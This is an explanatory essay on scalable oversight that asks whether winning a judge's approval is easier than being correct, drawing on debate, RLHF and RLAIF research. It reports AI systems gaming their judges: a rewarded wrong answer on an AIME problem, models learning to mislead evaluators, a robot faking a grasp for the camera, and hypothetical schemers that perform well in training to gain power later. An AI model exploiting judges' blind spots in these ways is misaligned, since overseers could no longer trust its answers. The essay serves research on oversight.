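# Is it easier to convince a judge than to be correct?

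## Judges, generators and what it means for convincing to be easier

Developers train many AI systems by having a judge, either a person or a second AI system, decide whether each answer is acceptable. Training then makes the approved kinds of answer more common. This works well as long as the judge approves answers because they are correct. If the judge also approves some wrong answers because they seem right, the system can raise its score by producing more of those too.

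A problem from the 1988 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students, gives a small example. During the day a boss brings a secretary nine letters, numbered in order of delivery, and puts each one on top of the pile. Whenever there is time, the secretary types the top letter. At lunch the secretary says only that letter 8 is done. The task is to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Google model, late in its training, answered 128. In the model's solution, each of letters 1 to 7 is either still in the pile or out of it, so there are 2^7 = 128 possible piles. Letter 9 then arrives on top, and the secretary works down. The judge, a smaller Google model, repeated the steps, rated the reasoning as sound and accepted the answer.

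It is wrong because the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch as well, or the boss may bring it later in the afternoon. If letters 5 and 2 remain, the possible orders are 5-2, 9-5-2, 5-9-2 and 5-2-9, but the solution counted only the second. In general, k leftover letters allow one order without letter 9 and k + 1 orders with it. Adding these up over all 128 piles gives 128 + 576 = 704. The teaching site LIVE by Po-Shen Loh gives the same answer on its page *1988 AIME Problem 15*. The judge's summary put letter 9 last, while the solution put it first. Both orders are possible, so that discrepancy alone could have exposed the mistake.

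One side holds that, as AI systems grow more capable than their judges, working out the right answer and explaining it will remain the easiest way to win approval, because a false answer has to fit with everything else that is true. The other side holds that giving answers like 128 will become easier, because every judge has blind spots and a capable enough system will find them.

### How approval becomes a reward

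The *judge* is the person or model that decides whether to accept an answer without access to the correct one. The *generator* is the person or model that produces the answer or argument the judge sees.

In reinforcement learning, the generator makes many attempts, each attempt receives a score called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the generator to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. In chess, the rules can supply the reward, and in mathematics a simple checker can do so if somebody already knows the answer. Creative writing and the design of scientific experiments have no such checker. For these tasks, developers rely substantially on ratings from human experts or language models (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*).

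OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) illustrates the human version with a simulated robot learning to do a backflip. A person watches two short clips of the robot and picks the one that looks more like a backflip. A program then fits a *reward model*, a function that best explains the person's choices so far, and reinforcement learning trains the robot to score well on that function. The person then compares new pairs of clips, mostly ones for which the reward model's predictions are uncertain, and the cycle repeats. The person made about 900 choices in under an hour while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of practice, so the reward model did nearly all of the scoring. The same procedure applied to language models is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

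*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) separates three quantities: correctness, which is what the developers want; the rating a person gives in a few minutes; and the reward model's imitation of that rating. Training directly optimizes only the third. *Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward without improving what the developers meant it to measure. Sometimes the result is obvious nonsense that the reward model scores highly but any person who looks at it will reject. But the reward model learned from people, and if it picked up their weaknesses, the output it wrongly rewards may fool them too.

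A language model can also do the judging, which makes the procedure reinforcement learning from AI feedback (the RLAIF of the title above). In the training that produced the 128 solution, the judge voted eight times on every solution and the reward was the share of favourable votes, so six favourable votes earned 0.75. The judge did not change during training, so a trick that worked on it once could keep working.

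*Optimization against a judge* means training or selecting a generator by how often the judge accepts its outputs. It also includes sampling a hundred answers and keeping the one the judge rates highest, even though this involves no training.

A judge can err by accepting a wrong answer (a false positive) or rejecting a right one (a false negative). The *false-positive rate* is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, so a judge that sees 200 wrong answers and accepts 30 has a rate of 15%, however well it does on correct ones. Elasky and colleagues point out that false positives do more damage in training, because a false negative only withholds a reward from good work, while a false positive rewards flawed reasoning. The rate also depends on which wrong answers the judge sees. A judge that catches nearly every careless mistake may do much worse once optimization has filtered those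 out and left the *convincing falsehoods*, the wrong answers that the judge accepts together with their supporting arguments.

In *consultancy*, a single generator argues for one answer before a judge, and nobody opposes it. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) assign the consultant its answer, and the judge asks probing questions for a fixed number of rounds. In what other experimenters call open consultancy, the consultant picks its own answer. *Debate* adds an opponent. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game in which two AI systems state their answers to a question and take turns making short statements, after which a human judge names the winner. One side's gain is the other's loss. In some later versions, a critic attacks the generator's solution, and if the generator earns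 0.75, the critic earns 0.25. The original proposal rests on the claim that lying in such a game is harder than refuting a lie.

### Four meanings of "easier"

"Easier" can refer to at least four different comparisons between convincing a judge and being correct, and a falsehood can have an advantage in one and a disadvantage in another.

Convincing a judge can be easier than being correct in the sense that more convincing falsehoods exist than convincing truths, but those falsehoods may still be harder to find. Suppose a judge accepts any file as the genuine contract if its digital fingerprint, a string of 256 bits computed from the file, matches the one on record. There are far more possible files than fingerprints, so a huge number of forgeries would pass, but only one real contract. Yet designers build fingerprint functions so that finding even one forgery would take an impractical amount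 of computing, while the holder of the real contract can simply hand it in.

The second meaning is ease of search, where a generator needs fewer attempts, or less thought, to find a convincing falsehood than a convincing truth. The letter problem looks like a case of this, since reaching 128 takes one shortcut, while reaching 704 takes a second round of counting. But a judge who asked whether the secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch would have exposed the error in 128.

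A third comparison is therefore how much extra work it takes to keep false statements consistent with each other and with what the judge can check. Sometimes it takes very little. Suppose a man who spent Tuesday evening at a restaurant tells an investigator that he stayed at home alone with a book. He can keep answering questions about that evening because the investigator can check almost nothing he says. His story fails only when the other side produces a witness, such as the waiter who served him.

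A falsehood may also be easier or harder to defend against a competent opponent, who can raise points that the judge would never have thought to ask about. Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. One side says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first side then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge's opinion may flip at each step, so the result depends on both sides having the time and skill to answer. A false proof might be thousands of pages long with one bad line in it. Writing it might take far more work than writing an honest proof of something else, which would make it harder to find by search, but it could still beat an opponent who is certain that the theorem is false and cannot find the bad line. This is an *obfuscated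 argument*, one with a flaw that neither the opponent nor the judge can find with a reasonable amount of work.

A related claim, the *truth advantage*, holds effort fixed: with equal skill and effort, arguing for a true position persuades more than arguing for a false one. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose a way to measure it. Have a model argue for the true answer in one conversation and for the false answer in another, and each time ask the judge how probable the model's answer is. If p_T is the judge's probability for the true answer in the first conversation and p_F its probability for the false answer in the second, the score is

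log p_T − log p_F.

With p_T = 0.8 and p_F = 0.6, the score is about 0.29, in favour of truth. The two probabilities need not add up to 1, because they come from separate conversations. The score can therefore be positive even when the judge is gullible, as in this example, where the judge leans towards the false answer whenever it hears the case for it.

The score also assumes that the generator can produce both answers. A model that cannot solve the letter problem cannot offer the correct answer, 704, except by luck. It can offer 128 or nothing, and if the judge ever accepts 128, offering it earns more reward on average. A generator might therefore still learn to produce falsehoods on questions that are too hard for it, even if the true answer had the advantage in every matched pair of arguments.

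### Lies, mistakes and indifference

Many convincing falsehoods are not lies. The most widely accepted definition of lying, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), is telling another person something one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. Someone who sincerely passes on a falsehood has therefore made a mistake rather than lied. A lie can also turn out to be true. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in a cemetery. He is sure this is false, but the comrade is there.

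The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described another possibility in his essay *On Bullshit* (1986). A liar has to think he knows the truth, because he is trying to fit a particular falsehood into the surrounding facts. Frankfurt's bullshitter does not care whether his statements are true so long as they serve his purpose, and some of them may well be true. Stokke and Fallis (2025), in *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars*, call this indifference to truth and falsity "alethic indifference". The bullshitter is ready to fake the context too, so the surrounding facts constrain him less than they constrain the liar. Frankfurt added that this freedom does not necessarily make the bullshitter's task easier.

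Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, quantify the distinction for language models. For each of many statements, they estimate the model's internal belief as the probability it gives to "true" in a multiple-choice question, then record whether the model claims that the statement is true. Their Bullshit Index is 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between belief and claim. The index is near 0 when the model claims what it believes (r near +1). It is also near 0 when the model lies by systematically claiming the opposite (r near −1), because a liar's claims depend on his beliefs as closely as an honest speaker's do. An index near 1 means that the claims have little to do with the beliefs. A model that faithfully reports mistaken beliefs scores low, as it should. It is contested whether language models have beliefs at all, but the index requires only that their internal probabilities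 act somewhat like beliefs.

Optimization against a judge can produce convincing falsehoods without any intention to deceive. The algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely and never compares them with the facts. In an example from OpenAI, a robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping to the people watching. The training didn't require the robot to have any idea what those people could see. Presumably some early movement happened to look like a grasp, somebody preferred the clip, and the reward made similar movements more likely. The 128 solution could also have come from an honest error that was rewarded. Wen and colleagues found that models trained on approval can learn to mislead human evaluators, and they call this behaviour "unintended sophistry". They mean that the developers didn't intend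 it, which leaves open what, if anything, the model intends.

*The Polite Liar* (2025) goes further and argues that training on human preferences makes a model indifferent to truth in Frankfurt's sense, because the reward depends on satisfaction and not on truth. That seems too strong, because the reward does favor true answers when a rater can tell a right answer from a wrong one and prefers the right one. This effect weakens where the rater can no longer tell the difference, and how soon that happens depends on the rater.

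### What the judge knows, can check and has time for

A falsehood that fools one judge may not fool another. A judge can be at a disadvantage to the generator because it has less information or because it is less capable. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) includes both cases. In some of its reading tasks, the debaters have an article that the judge cannot see, while in other tasks everyone has the same information and the judge is simply the weaker model. A debater can help with a missing article by quoting from it, but it is much less clear what helps a judge who can see every line of a solution and cannot follow it. The *capability gap* is how much more capable the generator is than the judge at a given task, and it can be wide on one task and absent on another.

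Checking can make up for some of this. The programmers who judged for Wen and colleagues could write test cases and run the program, so they could catch failures without understanding the code. But in a pilot, such judges wrote an average of only 2.4 tests per program, all simple, and a program that breaks only on very large numbers would pass tests like those. The judge in the letter problem had no calculator, search engine or way to run code. It had instructions to reject any solution that relied on an advanced theorem without proving it, and a warning that the generator might cite theorems that do not exist.

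The time a judge has also matters. Wen and colleagues gave their judges ten minutes for a program and three minutes for a question about a passage of some 5,000 tokens (words and pieces of words), which is more than most people can read in three minutes. The correct answers to the passage questions came from groups of three to five people who read the same passages with no time limit, so much of the judges' difficulty in finding the correct answer came from the time limit.

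## The argument that truth has an advantage over falsehood

Ancient Greek writers argued about judges who knew too little or had too little time. In Plato's *Gorgias* (trans. W.R.M. Lamb, 1925), the teacher of rhetoric Gorgias describes visiting patients with his brother, a doctor. Some refused medicine or surgery, and Gorgias could persuade them when the doctor could not. He claims that if an orator and a doctor both spoke before a city's Assembly, each asking for the post of physician, the Assembly would choose the orator. Socrates gets him to concede that this would work on a crowd that knows nothing about medicine, but not on doctors. The orator can win over such a crowd without learning any medicine, as long as he seems to them to know more than the doctor.

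Aristotle argued in his *Rhetoric* that true and just things naturally tend to win, so when judges decide wrongly, the speakers on the right side must have argued badly. He thought that people have a good enough instinct for truth, and that true things are "practically always easier to prove and easier to believe in". But he also thought that some people cannot be instructed, and that exact knowledge does little to convince them. He added that courts decide at short notice, and that jurors ruling on other people's affairs tend to give in to the speakers, while citizens voting on their own interests are more careful. He wanted speakers to practise arguing both sides so that they could answer an opponent who argued unfairly.

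In *Areopagitica* (1644), John Milton urged Parliament to reconsider a law from the previous year that required licences for printing, as Stephen Solomon explains in *History Speaks*. His argument relied on refutation, which he called the surest way to suppress a falsehood. "Who ever knew Truth put to the worse in a free and open encounter?" he asked. But Cambridge University Library describes the freedoms he wanted as "partial and restricted", and by 1649, according to the American free-speech group FIRE, his government job included censoring books before publication.

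John Stuart Mill thought the comforting version of this idea was plainly false. In *On Liberty* (1859), he wrote that the Reformation had broken out at least twenty times before Luther and been put down every time. These cases do not contradict Milton, because persecution is not a free and open encounter. But Mill also thought that people are often as zealous for error as for truth. He did allow that truth has one advantage, which is that people tend to rediscover a true opinion after persecutors stamp it out, until it reappears at a time when it can survive. However, people also rediscover some errors, such as perpetual-motion machines, and the advantage may take centuries to appear, which is too long to help a judge who has ten minutes.

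The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gives a more recent version of the argument in *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017). He calls documentaries, rhetoric and violence symmetric weapons because they work equally well for either side. For example, a health institute can make a moving documentary about a smoker who got lung cancer, and a tobacco company can make one about a man whose cancer came from asbestos. If both hire good film-makers, Alexander expects the films to be equally convincing whatever the facts are. He calls logical debate an asymmetric weapon because, when done properly, it can only prove true things. But valid logic can lead from false premises to a false conclusion, so the debaters also need true premises. Alexander says a productive debate requires that both people choose to take part, accept that they might be wrong, stick to the subject, and have no audience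 cheering them on. He admits that these ideal conditions may never occur in real life.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei tried to give truth a similar advantage through the rules of a game. According to Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, debate grew out of Christiano's search for ways to break complex questions into easier ones that a model could answer honestly. Their central claim is that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie", though they treat whether this holds in any particular setting as an empirical question. If it does, they hope that training will lead to a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy, and that both debaters will then tell the truth as convincingly as they can in order to win, even if they don't value honesty.

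### The argument in five premises

None of these writers set the argument out in full, but a version that covers most of what they had in mind would be:

1. A false position contains a flaw, meaning a statement or step that someone could check and find wrong.
2. A capable opponent can find the flaw.
3. The opponent can show it to the judge briefly.
4. The judge recognises the flaw once the opponent has shown it.
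5. The judge then rejects the position.

If all five premises hold, a false position loses to a capable opponent. But if each premise held nine times out of ten, independently of the others, the opponent would defeat only about 59% (0.9^5) of false positions.

The argument works fully in an example from Irving and colleagues, counting prime numbers. Suppose a debater claims there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. She then has to say how many there are from 1 to 8 and how many from 9 to 16. The true counts are four and two, so to reach seven she has to give a false count for at least one half. If she says there are three from 9 to 16, her opponent picks that half and she has to split it again. There is one prime from 9 to 12 and one from 13 to 16, so she might say there are two from 13 to 16. After two more rounds she could end up claiming that 15 is prime. The judge only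 has to check that her numbers add up and that 15 is 3 × 5. Each round halves the range, so exposing a lie about the number of primes up to a million would take only about 20 rounds.

Some falsehoods contain no such flaw. The halving method also works for checking a long simulation, but Irving and colleagues point out that it fails if the simulation has random steps. A dishonest debater can choose random events that are each plausible but together produce an extremely unlikely result. For example, someone could present 20 heads in a row as a typical result of tossing a fair coin 20 times. No single toss is suspicious, but the chance of getting all heads is less than one in a million. The opponent can expose this by pointing to the total number of heads, but a complicated simulation may have nothing so simple to point to.

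A liar who can keep changing position is also harder to beat. Irving and colleagues tested this with two programs that could see a handwritten digit and a judge that could not. The honest program tried to get the judge to choose the true digit, the liar tried to mislead the judge, and they took turns revealing four pixels in total. When the liar had to name a false digit at the start, the honest program won 85.2% of the games. When the liar could win by getting the judge to choose any wrong digit, the honest program won only 59.7%. Part of the difference must come from the judge choosing among ten digits instead of two, but the liar could also adapt to the pixels the honest program had already revealed.

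Even if there is a flaw, the opponent has to find it. In the holiday debate, an opponent who didn't know about the passport might have lost to a bad suggestion. Irving and colleagues worry that a debater much stronger than its opponent could get away with lies, so they propose having a model debate a copy of itself. This makes the two sides equally skilled, but hiding a flaw may still be easier than finding one, as with obfuscated arguments. In the prime-counting game, the opponent also has to know which count is false, which could take an enormous amount of computing for a large range. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) notes that the original theory assumed the honest side could simulate an exponential number of steps.

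Showing a flaw can take very little evidence. Irving and colleagues built a game in which two players look at a photograph and argue over whether it shows a cat or a dog. The judge cannot see the photograph, and each player may reveal only one pixel. For example, the honest player might say that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye, and the liar might say that it is a blade of grass. The honest player replies that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. They continue until they disagree about a single pixel, which the honest player reveals. The researchers played the game informally and found lying extremely difficult, as long as the players knew what they were doing.

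The liar loses because the players cannot fake the pixel. But suppose that only the two debaters see a coin land, and they have no way to show the judge the result. One says heads and the other says tails. The honest debater knows the other's answer is wrong but cannot prove it to the judge.

### Whether judges recognise a flaw when they see one

Gorgias's imaginary Assembly hears from both the doctor and the orator, so the doctor can point out the orator's mistakes. Gorgias still expects the orator to win, because the audience cannot tell who is right.

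Irving and colleagues give an example in which the judge doesn't need expertise. Two debaters are checking a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. They agree that the "free functor" is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique. One of them nevertheless denies that the free functor is unique. A judge who doesn't understand these terms can still see that this debater is wrong. It is unclear whether people could do this reliably, and the researchers expect readers to feel uneasy about it. They also worry about *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument by one's existing beliefs rather than by its validity. If a debater opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, the opponent may not be able to change the judge's mind.

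The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that people are better at evaluating other people's arguments than at producing good ones. In their view, people reason largely to convince each other, and have become good at spotting misleading arguments because accepting one can hurt them. If this is right, a judge could be much worse than the generator at constructing an argument and still be good enough to assess it.

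*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) compares these two abilities in people and in reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The researchers took correct solutions to mathematics problems and spoiled the reasoning without changing the final answer. They shuffled the steps, cut an essential step, deleted a premise from the question, or had a model write a circular argument. Graders had to give full marks to flawless solutions and lower marks to flawed ones. A grader who only solved the problem and compared the answers would miss the flaw.

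| | Problems solved | Spoiled solutions marked down |
|---|---|---|
| 195 people | 80.8% | 74.5% |
| GPT 5 | at least 94.7% | 51.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 (best of nine models) | at least 94.7% | 83.4% |

The rows are not strictly comparable because the people worked only on grade-school problems. The models also worked on harder problems, which they graded less accurately.

The human results support Mercier and Sperber less than they may seem to. People spent less time grading than solving, which suggests that grading was easier. But they were slightly less accurate at grading, even though someone who decided at random whether to give full marks would be right half the time, while guessing rarely solves a mathematics problem. When the spoiled solution was missing a step, people graded little better than chance.

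They also marked down about 17% of the flawless solutions. This is a problem for the five premises, which explain why false positions lose but not why true ones survive. An opponent can claim to have found a flaw in a sound argument, so the judge has to recognise false accusations as well.

The models' mistakes showed what Sun and colleagues call *answer confirmation bias*, in which a model works out the right answer, finds it in the solution and then overlooks or excuses the bad reasoning. In one problem, a boy had 60 toy vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The spoiled solution cited an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and correctly stated that there were 20 trucks. GPT 6 Astra credited the student with an equation the student had never written and gave full marks.

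To test whether the final answer was responsible for the verdicts, they took spoiled solutions that four smaller models had accepted and added 1 to the final answer. They recorded each model's internal activity as it read the wrong answer, then substituted that activity while the model read the original solution. This reversed between 52% and 86% of the verdicts, depending on the model, even though the reasoning had not changed.

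When the reasoning and the answer were both wrong, each of the nine main models caught at least 97.4% of the flawed solutions, but the models could solve these problems themselves. A judge facing a more capable generator often can't solve the problem, so it has to rely on checking the steps. It might read those steps more strictly, though, because it has no answer of its own to confirm, a possibility that Sun and colleagues did not test.

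Their graders also had to find the flaws unaided, while in a debate an opponent can point them out to the judge, which should make the judge's task easier. But the models sometimes noticed something odd and then made up a justification for it, so directing the judge to the right line may not always be enough.

### When a flaw should cost the debate

A judge who recognises a flaw in an argument still has to decide whether to accept its conclusion. The spoiled solutions had correct answers, so a judge who rejected an answer because of the flawed reasoning would have been wrong.

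Irving and colleagues nevertheless want a debater to lose over a single flaw, even if the opponent ignores the rest of the debater's argument. This rule keeps debates short and suits a proof, in which every step is necessary, but it works less well for a detective's case. If five weak clues point to the same suspect, one can turn out to be worthless without making the suspect innocent. The researchers suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak clue only if the other side has overstated it. They also expect some judges to keep believing an emotionally powerful point after the opponent has shown that a different point was misleading.

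The original proposal required the judge to vote against any debater whom the opponent caught in a lie. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes debates without this rule. The judge can then forgive an honest debater's careless mistake, but a liar can also lose one point and still win the debate on the others.

### What a speaker gains from being free to lie

A sophist, someone who will argue for whatever suits him, has a simple reply to all this. A speaker who is free to say anything can say everything that an honest speaker can, and more. His best speech must therefore be at least as persuasive as the honest speaker's best. If H is the set of honest speeches, F is the set of all possible speeches, and p(s) is the probability that speech s convinces the judge, then H is part of F, and so

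max p(s) over s in F ≥ max p(s) over s in H.

A speaker who is free to lie can be at least as persuasive as one who must be honest. But the two may be equally persuasive, because the most persuasive speech may be an honest one. This also doesn't show that any false position is more persuasive than the true one, because the free speaker can choose which position to argue for. A speaker who has to argue that the Earth is flat cannot use the best honest speech for a round Earth.

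The inequality also assumes that the same words are equally convincing no matter who says them. A judge may believe a witness who would go to prison for lying and doubt the same statement from someone who risks nothing. In that case, giving up the freedom to lie makes the speaker more persuasive.

The main answer to the sophist is that he compares speakers whom the judge hears alone, as in consultancy or when an AI system tries to talk someone into or out of a conspiracy theory. A different speech may be best when somebody can reply. Suppose an honest speech convinces the judge 70% of the time and an exaggerated one 80%. An opponent finds little to attack in the honest speech, so its success rate falls only to 65%, but he exposes the exaggeration in the other, and its rate falls to 30%. A speaker should therefore exaggerate if he expects no reply, but be honest if he expects one. In the second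 case, being free to lie neither helps nor hurts him. If the opponent cannot find the exaggeration, however, the exaggerated speech still convinces the judge 80% of the time, and the sophist is right.

Replying also takes effort. The Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini remarked in 2013 that refuting bullshit takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. This doesn't contradict Irving and colleagues' claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, because Brandolini meant the effort of making a false statement, while they mean the difficulty of winning with one against an opponent.

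Brandolini's asymmetry matters more when an opponent has to refute every false claim than when refuting one is enough. Suppose a false claim takes one minute to make and ten minutes to refute, and a speaker makes ten of them. An opponent who has to answer them all needs 100 minutes. Competitive debating is roughly like this, because speakers lose credit for leaving an argument unanswered. If the speaker loses as soon as one claim is refuted, the opponent needs only ten minutes and has ten claims to choose from. Brandolini's remark therefore fits best where people believe a claim until someone refutes it and the speaker can move on to the next one without penalty, as often happens on social media.

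Even when one refutation is enough, it may take too long to present. If each side has five minutes, the opponent cannot finish a ten-minute explanation. The prime-counting game avoids this by making the liar do most of the explaining. In each round she has to provide two new numbers, and her opponent only has to point to the wrong one.

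## Counting the falsehoods that would convince

An opponent needs to find only one flaw to defeat a false position, but many judges hear no opponent. For them, the number of convincing falsehoods may matter more. Every answer in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination is a whole number from 0 to 999, so the letter problem has one right answer and 999 wrong ones. If a generator could write a solution that fooled the judge for just 1% of the wrong answers, the judge could be convinced of about ten wrong answers but only one right one.

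The general argument has three premises:

1. A hard question has few right answers and many wrong ones.
2. The judge would accept some fixed share of the wrong ones.
3. Optimization against the judge responds only to acceptance, so it is indifferent between right and wrong answers that the judge accepts.

If all three hold, the generator will probably end up with a convincing falsehood. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) describes the general form of such arguments: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y.

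This works if the process draws roughly evenly from the whole space, as a lottery does, but a generator doesn't draw evenly. Given the letter problem, it will presumably produce 128 far more often than 317, because a tempting shortcut leads to 128 and nothing in particular leads to 317.

### From attempts to accepted answers

Suppose a generator answers a hard question 1,000 times and gets it right 10 times. The judge accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, so it accepts 9 right answers and about 49 wrong ones. Only 9 of the 58 accepted answers, or about 15%, are right. If the same judge sees 1,000 answers to an easier question, 600 of them right, it accepts 540 right answers and 20 wrong ones, so 96% of the accepted answers are right.

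The number of possible wrong answers plays no part in this calculation. The 990 wrong attempts could be 990 different answers or the same answer 990 times. What matters is how likely the generator is to produce each answer and how likely the judge is to accept it:

odds that an accepted answer is right = odds that an attempt is right × (acceptance rate for right answers ÷ false-positive rate)

This judge's acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 90/5 = 18. Odds of 10 to 990 become 2 to 11, and odds of 600 to 400 become 27 to 1. For most accepted answers to be right, the generator has to be right in more than 1 of every 19 attempts.

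Measured judges vary a lot. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automated judges, reports that one language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. A stricter judge, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. Its wrong answers were artificial, though, and a generator's own mistakes might be harder to spot. Putting these rates into the formula gives:

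| Judge | Accepted answers that are right, if 10 of 1,000 attempts are | If 600 of 1,000 attempts are |
|---|---|---|
| Invented example (90% and 5%) | 15% | 96% |
| Language model on MATH-500 | 2% | 79% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 23% | 98% |

Even the strict judge accepts mostly wrong answers when the generator is right only 1% of the time.

Making more attempts does not solve this. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied systems that keep generating solutions until one passes a check, such as a set of tests for a program. Another attempt does not lower the chance that a wrong solution passes, so false positives limit the accuracy of the accepted solutions however many attempts the system makes. When wrong solutions were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten, probably because easy questions get a right answer early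 and later attempts go to questions that the generator usually gets wrong.

### Random errors and blind spots

Training also changes what the generator produces next. Suppose the developers retrain the generator to reproduce its accepted answers in the same proportions, collect new answers, and repeat. On the hard question, 1% of attempts are right at the start. If every wrong answer has a 5% chance of acceptance each time the judge sees it, the odds of a right answer improve 18-fold each round. The share of right answers rises to 15%, then 77%, then 98%, even though most of the answers the judge accepted at first were wrong.

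The third premise is therefore false for this judge. Optimization favours right answers because they earn a reward more often. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives the same condition for GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The generator moves towards right answers if the judge accepts them more often than wrong ones, stops learning if the two rates are equal, and moves towards wrong answers if the judge accepts those more often.

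But a 5% false-positive rate can also mean that the judge always accepts the same 5% of wrong answers and always rejects the rest. After the first round, 15% of the accepted answers are right, as before. From then on, the judge accepts every remaining wrong answer but only 90% of the right ones, so the share of right answers falls to 14% in the second round and keeps falling.

Random errors seem fairly harmless in practice. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models to write programs while adding random errors to the rewards. The best average score on the real tests was 0.892 with false-positive and false-negative rates of 5%, 0.869 with both at 30%, and 0.781 with both at 50%, where the verdict on a program is no better than a coin toss. Most of these figures come from single runs, so small differences between them mean little.

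But real judges also have blind spots. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) looked at how eight language models judged 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems. For a third of those answers, at least six of the eight models accepted the answer. If each model had tossed a coin instead, that would have happened for only about 14%. Either these judges accept most wrong answers or the same wrong answers tend to fool them all, and in both cases a second opinion from another model is less useful than it seems.

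### Does counting prove too much?

The best-known dispute over counting arguments in AI safety concerns goals rather than answers. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asks whether training might produce a *schemer*, an AI system that performs well in training to gain power later. Almost any long-term goal could motivate scheming, such as having as many paperclips or staples as possible, because power helps with nearly everything. A system that performs well for some other reason needs a much more specific goal. Most of the possible systems that would perform well are therefore schemers, so other things equal, training should produce one.

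Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks cannot learn to add. Researchers trained a network on 992 of the 100 million possible sums of two four-digit numbers. With 19,999 possible totals, there are 19,999^99,999,008 ways to answer the remaining problems. Only one of them is addition, and almost all the others are wrong almost everywhere. Yet the network learned to answer sums it had not seen. Ordinary training does not find the bad solutions, although they are available. Other researchers have deliberately produced networks that classify their training images almost perfectly but do no better than chance on new ones.

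Belrose and Pope also object that the count depends on how one divides up the possibilities. A die has six faces, but it can point in countless directions as it falls, and someone who gave each direction an equal chance would expect dice to come to rest on their corners. The same is true of the letter problem. Counting final answers gives one right answer to 999 wrong ones. Counting written solutions gives no clear ratio, because the correct solution and the mistaken one can each be written in endless ways. Counting "right" and "wrong" as the only two possibilities gives even odds.

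Carlsmith had already raised a similar objection to his own argument. Very few arrangements of car parts make a car, but people can build cars because they don't arrange the parts at random. If Bob's area has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, that ratio is weak evidence about where he ate if he much prefers Mexican food. And if there were 2^100 schemers for every non-schemer, 100 steps of training would be enough to overcome the difference if each step halved the remaining possibilities in the right direction.

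He therefore doubts what he calls the strict counting argument, which goes directly from larger numbers to higher probability. He gives more weight to a "hazy" version: there seem to be many ways for a system to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves serious attention unless we have good reason to think training would avoid it. Belrose and Pope answer that networks also seemed to have many ways to memorise their training data without learning anything general, but mostly didn't.

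In a comment on their essay, the researcher Steven Byrnes defended counting, as long as one counts combinations of a network's internal settings rather than the rules they produce. A simple rule fixes only some of the settings and leaves the rest free, so a huge number of combinations produce the same rule. Counting combinations would therefore favour simple rules such as addition.

There is some evidence for this. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated how far a trained network's settings can change before its behaviour does. The region of settings with the same behaviour was smaller for an image classifier they had deliberately trained to do badly on new images than for a normal one. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) found the same pattern in other networks, even when the researchers had added wrongly labelled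 examples equal to only about 3% of the training set. Scherlis and Belrose call their results broadly consistent with the idea that networks learn good rules because those rules take up more room, but they want more research before accepting any specific version of it.

None of this shows what happens when the judge is fallible. The addition network learned from correct sums, so the simple rule that fitted them was addition. If the rewards come from a judge with blind spots, the rule that fits them best may be "give the answer that the judge will accept", and a network that is good at finding patterns in its training data could learn that rule. Carlsmith's 100 steps also help only if the reward at each step differs between the two kinds of system, which it doesn't when both get the same verdicts.

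### Reporting what is true or predicting what people will believe

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) examine a case where two rules earn exactly the same reward. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show under each possible plan and carries out plans whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans might end with a robber taking the diamond and tampering with the camera so that it still shows the diamond in place. To predict this video, the system has to represent the tampering internally. The developers therefore train an extra component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it only on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

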